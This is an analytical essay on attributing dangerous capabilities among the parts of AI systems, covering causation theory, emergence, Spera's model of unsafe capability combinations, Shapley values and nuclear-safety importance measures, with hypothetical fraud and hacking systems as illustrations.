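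### Why the newest part gets the blame

People rarely list every cause of an event. They name one and treat the rest as background. As Wright and Puppe recount, Arthur Schopenhauer noticed in the nineteenth century that we often call something "the cause" when it is the last change that completes a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. He and John Stuart Mill both held that, strictly speaking, the cause is the whole set.

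Mackie explains the habit with what he calls a *causal field*, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Suppose someone asks what caused a man's skin cancer. If they want to know why he developed it now and not earlier, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If they want to know why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, radiation can't be the answer, because all the men received it. The cause may then be something in his constitution.

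Suppose a model fails a hacking test for six months, then passes on the day it gets a new scaffold. The scaffold explains why the system passes now when it failed before. But if another company runs the same scaffold with an older model and fails, the model explains why the two companies got different results. Both answers are correct because they concern different comparisons.

Most people ask "why now?", so they blame the newest part. The question is sensible because the answer identifies a change that someone could reverse. But the answer depends on the order in which the parts were added. If the company had installed the scaffold first and upgraded the model later, the finished system would have had the same ability, but people would have blamed the model.

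People similarly blame unusual parts. Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) gave weight to departures from the normal course of things. For example, we blame a fire on a dropped cigarette and not on the oxygen in the room. In the letter-writing system, the email account is like the oxygen because every office has one. An investigator will therefore probably blame the unfamiliar scaffold, although the fraud needs both.

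Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, treats the choice of "*the* cause" as a question of responsibility that no causal test can settle. His example is the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. It sounds absurd to say that the missing nail was responsible for the kingdom's fall, but it would be just as absurd to deny that it was *a* cause, since the kingdom would have survived with the nail.

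"It was the scaffold's fault" can mean that adding the scaffold to this model made the difference, which an evaluator can test. It can also mean that the scaffold's developer should have done something differently, which depends on what the developer knew and what duties it had. Neither claim shows that the model is safe when others use it, or which part would be the best place to intervene.

### Four patterns

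The test results depend on how the parts work together. In the tables below, two parts vary at a time while the rest of the system stays fixed and so belongs to the background in Mackie's sense.

*Parts that add up.* A system uses a web scanner and a mail scanner to look for vulnerable machines on a network of 100. The two scanners find different machines. The table gives the number found.

| | Without the mail scanner | With the mail scanner |
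|---|---|---|
| Without the web scanner | 0 | 20 |
| With the web scanner | 30 | 50 |

This case is like Lewontin's pair of bricklayers. For each machine, the but-for test, Mackie's test and NESS all pick out the scanner that found it. Removing the web scanner loses 60% of the finds and removing the mail scanner loses the other 40%, so the shares in Rothman's sense add up to exactly 100%.

*Parts that are all required.* Here the table shows whether the letter-writing system sends tailored letters.

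| | Without the email account | With the email account |
|---|---|---|
| Without the search engine | No | No |
| With the search engine | No | Yes |

Both parts are causes under the but-for test and under NESS. They also pass Mackie's test, provided that the same letters could not have been produced another way, such as by a human fraudster writing them by hand. In Rothman's model the parts are slices of one pie, and removing either prevents every letter. Each therefore has a share of 100%, and the shares total 400% when the model and the scaffold are included.

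*Parts that substitute for each other.* The system now has its email account and a choice of two search engines.

| | Without engine B | With engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Without engine A | No | Yes |
| With engine A | Yes | Yes |

With both engines installed, neither is a but-for cause. Each one's share in Rothman's sense is zero, although removing both would stop all the letters. If both engines returned the facts that went into a letter, both are causes under NESS. Under Mackie's test, each is an INUS condition of such letters in general, but neither caused this one. If the scaffold stopped after engine A replied, engine A alone is a cause under both Mackie's test and NESS, but neither engine is a but-for cause.

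*One part that dominates.* The password system succeeds on this many of 100 accounts, if we suppose that the weak model finds none without the lookup service:

| | Without the lookup service | With the lookup service |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | 78 |
| Strong model | 2 | 80 |

The effects add here too, but removing the lookup service eliminates 97.5% of the successes, while replacing the strong model with the weak one eliminates 2.5%. If "dangerous" means success on at least half the accounts, the lookup service, but not the strength of the model, is a but-for cause of the danger.

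Mackie's test and NESS are less discriminating. When the strong model sends the query that returns a password, that query is a necessary part of a sufficient set, so the model is a cause of that success along with the service. This holds even though a ten-line script could have sent the query. Mackie says explicitly that a cause may be replaceable. To find out whether the model matters to the danger, an evaluator has to try replacing it.

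The NESS test gives disputed results when a dominant part and a weaker one contribute the same kind of thing. Wright and Puppe disagree about a motion that needs 2N votes, where one voter casts 2N in favour and another casts N. Wright counts the second voter as a cause, because if we describe the first as having cast "at least N" votes, the second voter's N are needed to guarantee that the motion passes. Puppe does not, because the first voter's votes were enough alone. Wright's version seems better for recording everything that contributed, and Puppe's for finding what a regulator would have to remove.

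A safety threshold can change one pattern into another. In the earlier example, the web scanner finds 30 machines and the mail scanner finds 20. If a developer classes the system as dangerous once it finds 40 machines, the danger requires both scanners, and under the but-for test both are causes. If the threshold is 25, the web scanner is enough and the mail scanner is not, so the web scanner dominates and is the only but-for cause. If the threshold is 15, either scanner is enough, so they are substitutes and neither is a but-for cause.

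## What it means for danger to emerge from a combination

The fraudulent letter-writing system consists of four ordinary parts. Saying that its danger "emerges" from their combination is ambiguous, because the word has several meanings and even one text can switch between them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls safety an emergent property of a whole organisation and its technology. It also uses "emergent functionality" for unexpected behaviour that appears as models become more competent. This second use need not involve a combination, since a model connected to nothing could have emergent functionality.

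### Emergence in philosophy

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the level below. He thinks consciousness is the only clear example. A phenomenon is *weakly emergent* if it is merely unexpected given the principles of the level below.

The letter fraud is not strongly emergent, because anyone who knows what the four parts do can work out that together they can send tailored letters. For the same reason, it is hardly unexpected. If an emergent danger had to be unexpected, it would stop being emergent once somebody published a warning about it. Chalmers accepts a similar consequence, and calls emergence a psychological property that depends partly on how hard an observer finds the deduction. That may be a good account of surprise, but the result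 of a safety test shouldn't depend on who reads it.

Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines emergence in a way that doesn't depend on an observer. It calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if the state can be derived from outside conditions and the rules that govern the parts, but only by simulation. Its main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. One five-cell starting pattern expands irregularly and throws off debris, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run the game. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that a description of them can be shorter than a full list of their contents.

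Bedau's definition may well fit thousands of cooperating agents, and it gives evaluators a reason to run a complicated system instead of reasoning about it. But it doesn't distinguish abilities that need a combination from abilities that don't. Usually the only way to find out what a model will output on its own is to run it, so many of the model's abilities might count as emergent from its weights.

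A simpler proposal is that a property is emergent if the whole has it and no part does. *The Material Mind* points out that weighing 70 kg would then be an emergent property of a person, since no part of the person weighs 70 kg. Chalmers raises the same objection, using filing cabinets and decks of cards as examples.

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, gives four conditions under which a property of a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts' contributions. Rearranging the parts or swapping them for equivalent ones must not change the property. Adding or removing parts must change only its amount. The property must survive taking the system apart and regrouping the parts. And the parts must not help or hinder one another in producing it. A property that fails any of these conditions is emergent, even if engineers can explain exactly how the parts produce it.

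The total number of machines found by the web scanner and the mail scanner meets Wimsatt's conditions, because each scanner finds its own machines whatever the other does. The ability to send tailored letters fails the fourth condition, because the search engine contributes nothing unless the model uses its results. Wimsatt's test is close to what an evaluator needs, but it counts too many dangers as emergent. The password system also fails the fourth condition, because its lookup service does nothing until something sends it a query, yet nearly all of the danger comes from that service.

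### Accidents without a failed part

Safety engineers talk about emergence because some accidents happen without any component breaking. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson distinguished accidents that begin with a broken component from *system accidents*, which arise from interactions among components. Her examples include the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander. Every component in both met its specification, but the designers had misunderstood how the components' behaviour would affect the whole system.

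Making each part more reliable does not prevent such accidents, and adding backups can make things worse. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to protect against errors. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) holds that losses in which every part works as designed are growing in number and importance, although many losses still begin with a broken component.

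*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI. It treats a model's benchmark scores as evidence about one component, which is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a system is safe. One comparison is with Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Similarly, a model's good safety record in one scaffold is weak evidence that it will be safe in another.

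Still, a danger doesn't necessarily come from a combination just because no part failed. The stolen-password service works as designed, and it is dangerous with almost anything that can query it. A disaster can also require a combination even when parts do fail. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how water entered a tank of toxic chemicals at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The explosion would not have been severe if the refrigeration unit had been running, or if the gauges had worked and someone had been watching them. Several other precautions could also have limited the harm.

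Leveson notes that engineers often prevent accidents by designing systems so that an accident requires several conditions that are unlikely to coincide. This protection is much weaker for AI systems because developers combine these conditions on purpose, for example by giving a model a search engine and an email account to make a useful product.

### The sense an evaluation needs

For attribution, a danger emerges from a combination of two or more components when the combination is dangerous but would stop being dangerous if any one component were removed. Such a combination is a *minimal unsafe set*. The danger may be completely predictable, and every component may work perfectly.

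As with the but-for test, the answer depends on what replaces the removed component. In the password system, the right replacement for the model is the ten-line script, because anyone who wanted the passwords could write one, so the danger doesn't depend on the model. The model in the letter-writing system is harder to replace, because a script could send everyone the same letter but couldn't tailor it to each recipient.

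The evaluator also has to choose a score above which the system counts as dangerous. Whether two components seem to reinforce each other can depend on the scale used for scoring.

### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose a system breaks into 10% of test machines in its basic form. A tool alone raises this to 30%, a better scaffold alone also raises it to 30%, and the two together raise it to 62%. Each addition is worth 20 points by itself, so adding the gains predicts 50%. The real figure is 12 points higher, which looks like an interaction. (Game theorists would call the 12 points the Harsanyi dividend of the pair.)

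Many statisticians would analyse these results with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The basic system's odds are 10/90, or 0.11. Either addition alone gives odds of 30/70, or 0.43, which is 3.86 times as high. If each addition multiplies the odds by 3.86 whether or not the other is present, the odds with both are

(10/90) × 3.86 × 3.86 ≈ 1.65

and the success rate is 1.65/(1 + 1.65), or 62%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale.

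Other assumptions give still other answers:

| How the two gains combine | Predicted success with both | Actual result compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Each multiplies the failure rate by 7/9 | 46% | 16 points higher |
| Each adds 20 points | 50% | 12 points higher |
| Each multiplies the odds by 3.86 | 62% | No difference |
| Each triples the success rate | 90% | 28 points lower |

The same four test results can therefore suggest that the tool and the scaffold strengthen each other's effects, have no influence on each other or interfere with each other, depending on the prediction they are compared with. The right prediction depends on how the parts work. If the tool and the scaffold each independently turn some failed attempts into successes, the failure rates should multiply. If a break-in has two stages and each addition triples the chance of passing a different one, the success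 rates should multiply. The odds scale is convenient partly because it never predicts a success rate above 100%.

Some interactions exist on every scale. Let *f* be any rule for converting success rates to another scale that always gives a higher value to a higher rate. There is no interaction on that scale if

f(both) − f(scaffold only) = f(tool only) − f(neither)

In the letter-writing system, the email account and the search engine take the place of the tool and the scaffold. With only one of them or neither, the system sends no tailored letters, so the right side is zero. With both, it sends them, so the left side is positive, and no choice of *f* can make the two sides equal.

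An evaluator should therefore report all four success rates, not just the size of the interaction. Percentage points are usually the right scale for estimating harm, because 12 more break-ins per 100 attempts means 12 more victims. Odds are more useful for predicting the same tool's effect on a system with a different starting success rate, if they fit the data.

As with the two scanners, whether the danger emerges from the combination depends on the safety threshold. At 50%, only the two additions together are dangerous, while at 25% each is dangerous on its own.

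### Smooth gains that look like jumps

A small improvement in a system's reliability at each step can produce a larger improvement in its chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the system succeeds at each with probability *p* regardless of how the others went, and one failure ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *p*²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average steps completed before a failure |
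|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 98% | 67% | 16.3 |

An evaluator who counts finished tasks sees the system go from usually failing to usually succeeding, while one who counts completed steps sees the average number of steps roughly double. The figures are only illustrative, because real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps.

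Even a simple scaffold can greatly raise a system's success rate. Suppose a model completes each step of a 20-step task 90% of the time. If the scaffold detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, with the same chance of success, the success rate per step rises to 99%. The system then finishes the task 82% of the time instead of 12%, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

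Long tasks can also create an interaction between components. Suppose a tool and a scaffold each raise the success rate per step from 90% to 94%, and together raise it to 98%, so their effects on a single step add. On a task where 20 such steps must all succeed, the system succeeds 12% of the time with neither, 29% with either one alone and 67% with both. That last figure is 21 percentage points higher than it would be if the two separate gains added.

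Researchers have debated similar effects in models that grow without new tools. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if models perform at chance level until they reach a certain scale and then do much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, but accepted that some jumps might be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

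*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mechanism in its simplest form. Let a hidden score rise steadily with a model's scale *s*:

z = a log s + b

If a benchmark counts a pass only when *z* exceeds a threshold, every model up to some size fails and every larger one passes. Averaging over different questions can have a similar effect. If a model gets worse at easy questions while getting better at hard ones, its overall score may stay flat for a while and then rise suddenly.

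Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested this explanation on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced accuracy with two continuous measures: the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. So the choice of measure doesn't seem to explain every jump.

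Other evidence favours gradual change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But comparing so many models by size could hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes a middle position, that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned.

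A jump in a dangerous ability is still dangerous, because a criminal who needs all 20 steps to succeed benefits from the 67% success rate however smoothly the system reached it. But evaluators can't infer a new mechanism inside the model or between the parts from a sudden rise in the score alone. They also have a reason to record success at each step, since those records can show that a system now failing most of the time is close to succeeding.

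### A formal model of unsafe combinations

When every part is necessary, percentages matter less than which parts are present. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, builds a mathematical model on that basis. Each node in the model is a capability, which he defines broadly enough to include models, tools and services as well as what they make possible. Each rule has a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and it fires only if all its inputs are present. Applied to the letter-writing system, the rules might be:

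- model + search engine → tailored letter
- tailored letter + email account → delivered letter
- delivered letter + scaffold → thousands of delivered letters

The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything the set can lead to, including the set itself. To find it, we start with the set, add the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. Starting from the four components, the first round adds a tailored letter, the second adds a delivered letter, and the third adds thousands of delivered letters. Without the email account, the process stops after the first round. Capabilities are never used up, so the closure can only grow, and a computer can find it quickly.

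Spera then marks some capabilities as forbidden and calls a set safe if its closure contains none of them. His central theorem is that two safe sets can combine to form an unsafe one. He proves this with just three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*.

1. The closure of {*u*₁} is {*u*₁}, because the rule also needs *u*₂. So {*u*₁} is safe.
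2. For the same reason, {*u*₂} is safe.
3. The closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which contains *f*. So the union is unsafe.

This could not happen if every rule had a single input. Every forbidden capability would then follow from a single starting capability, and any set containing that starting capability would already have been unsafe.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations of permissions for decades. The proof is sound, and it shows that approving each component separately does not guarantee a safe system. It does not establish how often approved components are dangerous together.

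The model also gives minimal unsafe sets an exact meaning. If the forbidden outcome is thousands of delivered letters, the only minimal unsafe set among the original components contains all four of them. Adding a second, equally good search engine creates another set, with the new engine in place of the old. To prevent the fraud, a regulator has to remove at least one member of every such set, so removing the email account is enough but removing one search engine is not. These sets resemble the pies in Rothman's model of disease. An evaluator who has the full list of sets can easily check a new system, which is unsafe exactly when it contains one of them.

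Checking whether a given set belongs on the list of minimal unsafe sets appears to be easy. For a set of ten capabilities, it takes 11 quick calculations, one for the closure of the whole set and one for the closure after leaving out each member in turn. The set is minimal if the whole set is unsafe and all ten smaller sets are safe. Spera therefore appears to be mistaken in claiming that even this check is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems that have no known fast solution.

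Finding one minimal unsafe set is also easy. One can start with an unsafe system and remove each component in turn, putting it back only if the system becomes safe without it. The components that remain form a minimal unsafe set. Finding all such sets is hard because there may be too many to list. For example, if a harmful task has 20 stages and each stage can be done with either of two tools, the 40 tools form 2²⁰ minimal unsafe combinations, more than a million.

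### How far the model can be trusted

Spera also tried to measure how often real tasks contain rules with several inputs. He examined 900 trajectories, or records of the steps in a task, from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public collections of tasks that use several tools. He found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of the trajectories (95% confidence interval: 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

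TaskBench comes with labels that show which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies. It counted a trajectory if some capability needed several others together and no chain of single-input rules could have produced that capability. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure measures how well the two people agreed, so the program could still have made errors that neither of them would make. Spera accepts that the program may have systematically counted too many or too few dependencies. Two further datasets are listed as pending.

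The 42.6% figure suggests that joint dependencies are common in tasks with many tools, so an evaluator can't dismiss them as a mathematical curiosity. But it isn't a rate of danger, because a joint dependency can be harmless. In Spera's example of a travel agent, booking a flight requires both a price calculation and a visa check.

The paper's Theorem 8.4 is false and contradicts its central result. The theorem is that the gain from adding a capability never increases as the starting set grows, a property called *submodularity*. But in the three-node example, the closures of {*u*₁}, {*u*₂} and {*u*₁, *u*₂} have 1, 1 and 3 members, so adding *u*₂ gains one capability if the starting set is empty and two if it is {*u*₁}. The gain increases because of the joint rule that the paper is about.

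The error matters in practice because Spera uses Theorem 8.4 to justify a shortcut. He claims that someone who repeatedly picks the capability with the largest immediate gain will reach at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock 100 capabilities but neither unlocks anything alone, while *w*₁ and *w*₂ each unlock one. With two picks, the shortcut selects *w*₁ and *w*₂, for a total gain of 4, counting the picks themselves. Picking *u*₁ and *u*₂ would gain 102. An evaluator who tried additions one at a time and pursued only the most promising would miss the dangerous pair in the same way. The central theorem is unaffected, since its proof doesn't depend on Theorem 8.4.

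The model is also limited because it treats each capability as either present or absent. The system that succeeds 10%, 30% or 62% of the time fits the model only after someone chooses the success rate that counts as having the capability, and a different threshold produces different rules. Spera leaves probabilistic rules to future work.

The model does not work for safeguards. It implies that every part of a safe system is safe, because removing a component can never add to the closure. But an AI model with a hacking tool and a perfect filter may be safe, and removing the filter makes it dangerous. Evaluators can treat safeguards as fixed conditions and analyze only the other components this way, but they then have to repeat the analysis whenever a safeguard changes.

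Finally, the calculation needs a complete list of rules. Anyone could write them down for the letter-writing system, but an evaluator testing a new model with a new tool usually doesn't know what the two can do together. If the list omits the rule that makes them dangerous, the closure will contain nothing forbidden and the system will pass as safe. Spera describes learning the rules from records of past tasks as an open problem, and such records can't contain a combination nobody has tried.

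## Dividing a measured capability among the parts

An evaluator who tests several versions of a system gets a score for each, but the people who asked for the tests usually want a summary, such as one number for the model and one for each tool. Several formulas produce such numbers. The formulas give the same results when the parts' effects add together, but otherwise their results can differ widely because they compare different versions of the system.

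### A worked example

Suppose a company starts with a weak model in a plain loop that runs its tool calls. It can then do any or all of the following: swap in a better model (M), add a tool (T), and replace the plain loop with a better scaffold (S). An evaluator gives all eight possible systems the same hacking test. The table shows invented gains over the starting system, in percentage points.

| No change | M | T | S | M and T | M and S | T and S | All three |
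|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 60 |

In the formulas below, v(A) is the gain from a set of changes A, and N is the set of all three changes.

The simplest measure of a part *i* is the gain from *adding it alone to the baseline*, v({i}). This gain is 5 points for the model, 5 for the tool and 0 for the scaffold. These sum to 10, although the finished system gains 60. An evaluator who tested the upgrades one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much.

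*Ablation* starts from the finished system and measures the loss when one part goes:

v(N) − v(N without i)

Putting the weak model back lowers the score by 60 − 5 = 55 points, removing the tool lowers it by 45, and restoring the plain loop lowers it by 30. These losses sum to 130 because, like Rothman's shares of a disease, they count joint effects more than once. Ablation is the right measure for a defender who can remove one part and wants to know how much that would help.

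The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players, lies between these two. The evaluator imagines building the system in every possible order, notes what each part adds at the moment it arrives, and takes the average. With three parts there are six orders:

| Order | M adds | T adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, T, S | 5 | 25 | 30 |
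| M, S, T | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| T, M, S | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| T, S, M | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| S, M, T | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| S, T, M | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **26.7** | **21.7** | **11.7** |

Every row sums to 60, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. For *n* parts the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

where the sum runs over every set A that leaves out *i*, |A| is the number of parts in A, and the factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of A come before *i*.

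*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual case for this rule. The rule is the only way to divide the whole total that meets three conditions. Two parts that always add the same amount get the same value. A part that never adds anything gets zero. If the evaluator sums the scores from two tests, each part's value is the sum of its values on the two tests. The first two conditions seem hard to reject. The third is less obvious, and the paper cites a game theory textbook that calls it mathematically convenient.

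The *Harsanyi dividend* measures groups instead of single parts. It is what a group adds beyond everything its smaller subgroups already account for:

d(A) = v(A) − the sum of d(B) over every smaller group B inside A

The model and the tool each have a dividend of 5, and the scaffold has a dividend of 0. The model and tool together gain 30 points, 20 more than the sum of their separate dividends, so the pair's dividend is 20. By the same calculation, the model and scaffold have a dividend of 10 as a pair, and the tool and scaffold have a dividend of 0. These six dividends sum to 40. All three parts together gain 60 points, so the trio's dividend is the remaining 20.

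Only 10 of the 60 points therefore come from parts acting alone, and the other 50 appear only when parts are combined. The Shapley values don't show this distinction, because they add each part's own points to an equal share of the dividend from every group it belongs to. The model gets its own 5, half of 20, half of 10 and a third of 20, which makes 26.7. Nothing in the test results supports splitting the dividends equally rather than some other way.

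A system whose parts don't interact, where the model always adds 26.7 points, the tool 21.7 and the scaffold 11.7, would have the same Shapley values. A reader who saw only these averages might expect removing the scaffold to lose 11.7 points, when the actual loss is 30. The averages also don't identify the minimal unsafe sets. If a gain of 50 points makes the system dangerous, the only such set contains all three changes. If 25 points is enough, the better model and the tool form one without the scaffold, so removing the scaffold would leave the system dangerous.

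The problem is easiest to see with two parts. In each row below, the system succeeds 100% of the time with both parts and 0% of the time with neither.

| | Each added alone | Each removed | Shapley values | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts required | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | +100 |
| Either part enough | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 | −100 |
| Effects add | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 |

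A regulator could stop the first system by removing either part, but would have to remove both parts to stop the second. The two systems have identical Shapley values but different dividends. They also differ in the gain from adding a part alone and the loss from removing it, and measuring these two numbers takes fewer runs than calculating the dividends.

### Measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they ask which of a reactor's thousands of components deserve the most attention. Their measures use the probability of an accident, Q, and the values it would take if component *i* had certainly failed or were certainly working. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives the formulas:

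Birnbaum importance = Q(i failed) − Q(i working)

risk achievement worth = Q(i failed) / Q

risk reduction worth = Q / Q(i working)

The first measure dates from 1969. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined the other two, using risk reduction worth to rank improvements by how much they could lower risk and risk achievement worth to rank existing features by how important it is for operators to keep them in working order.

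To apply these to a dangerous AI system, we can read "failed" as "the attacker has this component" and "working" as "the attacker lacks it". Risk reduction worth is then ablation written as a ratio. If the starting system in the worked example succeeds 10% of the time, the finished one succeeds 70% of the time, or 15% with the weak model put back. The better model's risk reduction worth is therefore 70/15, or about 4.7, compared with 2.8 for the tool and 1.75 for the scaffold.

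Unlike ablation, the other two measures can take account of how many people already have each part. In the letter-writing fraud, removing either the model or the email account stops every letter, so ablation scores the two equally. Suppose anyone can get the search engine and the scaffold, 50% of would-be fraudsters can get a capable model, 99% have an email account, and having one of these last two doesn't affect the chance of having the other. The probability that a given would-be fraudster can run the fraud is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

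| | Capable model | Email account |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Risk achievement worth | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Risk reduction worth | Undefined (division by zero) | Undefined (division by zero) |

Giving everyone a capable model would double the number of people able to commit the fraud, whereas giving everyone an email account would raise it by 1%. This is a reason to worry more about releasing the model, even though both parts are equally necessary. The calculation assumes the parts are independent, but fraudsters who can get one part are probably more likely to have the others. Rausand warns that the original definition of Birnbaum's measure fails when the parts aren't independent.

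Risk achievement worth also works for safeguards, where "failed" has its ordinary meaning. If a system causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 attempts with its filter working and in 50 of every 1,000 without it, the filter's risk achievement worth is 50.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), warned the US nuclear regulator that a group of components can matter to safety even if no single member does. The two interchangeable search engines are such a group, since each has a risk reduction worth of 1. The committee also pointed out that plants sorted components into categories using cut-offs that varied between applications, and that nobody knew how those cut-offs related to the frequency of reactor damage. It thought regulators should, where possible, base decisions on how much each option would change that frequency.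 This seems sound for AI too. A regulator choosing between two restrictions needs to know how much harm each would prevent, and can often estimate that without ranking components.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring an enhancement in units of training. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score when it has a tool. If a developer would need computation C′ to train a model that reaches the same score without the tool, then

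compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the tool improves performance on that test as much as training with five times the computation would. This helps in judging laws that apply only to large training runs, because it gives a rough idea of how much a cheap tool can improve a smaller model.

Their estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models up to GPT-4. Many of the estimated gains exceeded 20, including those from Toolformer's tools on the tests where it beat GPT-3, and from using a trained checker to pick the best of 100 mathematics answers. The agent scaffold LATS let GPT-3.5 outscore a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming benchmark, which implied a gain above 10, but at roughly 80 times the running cost.

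Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers rather than running experiments, so most of their figures are lower bounds from comparing a small enhanced model with a larger plain one. When they extrapolated from a few points on a trend line, they got a ratio of 1.2 million for one combination of enhancements on a mathematics benchmark, and they acknowledged that some of these estimates were implausibly high. The ratio can be very large when further training barely improves the score, even if the enhancement helps only a little. There is no meaningful ratio when the bare model can't do the task at all, as with the Minecraft agent.

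A component's compute-equivalent gain also depends on what else the system contains. Suppose the better model in the worked example took ten times as much computation to train as the weak one. In the starting system, the tool and the better model each add 5 points, so the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 10. With the better scaffold already in place, the tool still adds 5 points but the better model adds 15, so the tool's gain falls below 10. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the joint gain from several enhancements on one task was usually much lower than the product of their separate gains, but they found too few studies that reported both.

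### A test of all 32 combinations

Researchers rarely test every combination of an agent's parts, because the number of combinations doubles with each added part. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests every combination of five parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each part is a block of instructions in the prompt. The planning block, for example, contains an instruction to work out what information the model still needs before each action.

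The main tests used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and GSM8K questions are school mathematics problems. Other tests used a 70-billion-parameter Llama, two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The full set of five parts was never clearly the best. On HotpotQA, which Liu scored from 0 to 1 by how well the words of an answer matched the correct one, the small Llama averaged 0.233 over ten runs with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five parts. On the mathematics problems it got 43% right with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five. The larger Llama scored 0.441 with the best smaller set and 0.372 with the full set, but this was a single run and the gap could be chance. Claude Haiku scored about the same with tool use alone (0.396) as with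 all five (0.398). Extra instructions may confuse weak models, in which case the result provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The Shapley values for the small Llama on HotpotQA were:

| Part | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

A negative value means adding the part lowered the score on average. Planning's 95% confidence interval, from −0.055 to −0.003, is entirely below zero. The reason may be that the agent could take at most four steps, which left little to plan.

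Liu reports that tool use accounts for 70% of the total, but that total counts negative values as positive. With their signs kept, the five values sum to about 0.16. Tool use alone contributed more than this net gain, because memory and planning had negative values. The tool-use block also contained the command for submitting an answer, so part of its value may come from letting the agent submit its work.

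A formula that gives each part a fixed effect and adds the effects together explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores, which suggests that the parts hardly interact. This seems to conflict with the result of Liu's test for diminishing returns, the property that Spera wrongly claims in Theorem 8.4. Each comparison in the test added the same part to a smaller scaffold and to a larger one that contained the smaller. In 183 of the 325 comparisons (56%), the part helped the larger scaffold more.

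The good fit comes mostly from tool use. The 16 systems with tool use averaged 0.204 and the 16 without it averaged 0.043, a difference that alone explains about 86% of the variance. The separate effects of the other four parts explain only about 40% of the remaining variance. So an additive formula can fit the whole table well but poorly predict the results of the choices left to a developer who already has the tool.

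The 183 violations also do not show that the parts interact much, because the count ignores the size of each violation, and only 17 were larger than 0.10. If the effects added exactly, the two gains in each comparison would be equal apart from noise, and about half the comparisons would count as violations by chance. Liu's confidence interval for the rate runs from 43% to 66%, so the rate may not differ from chance.

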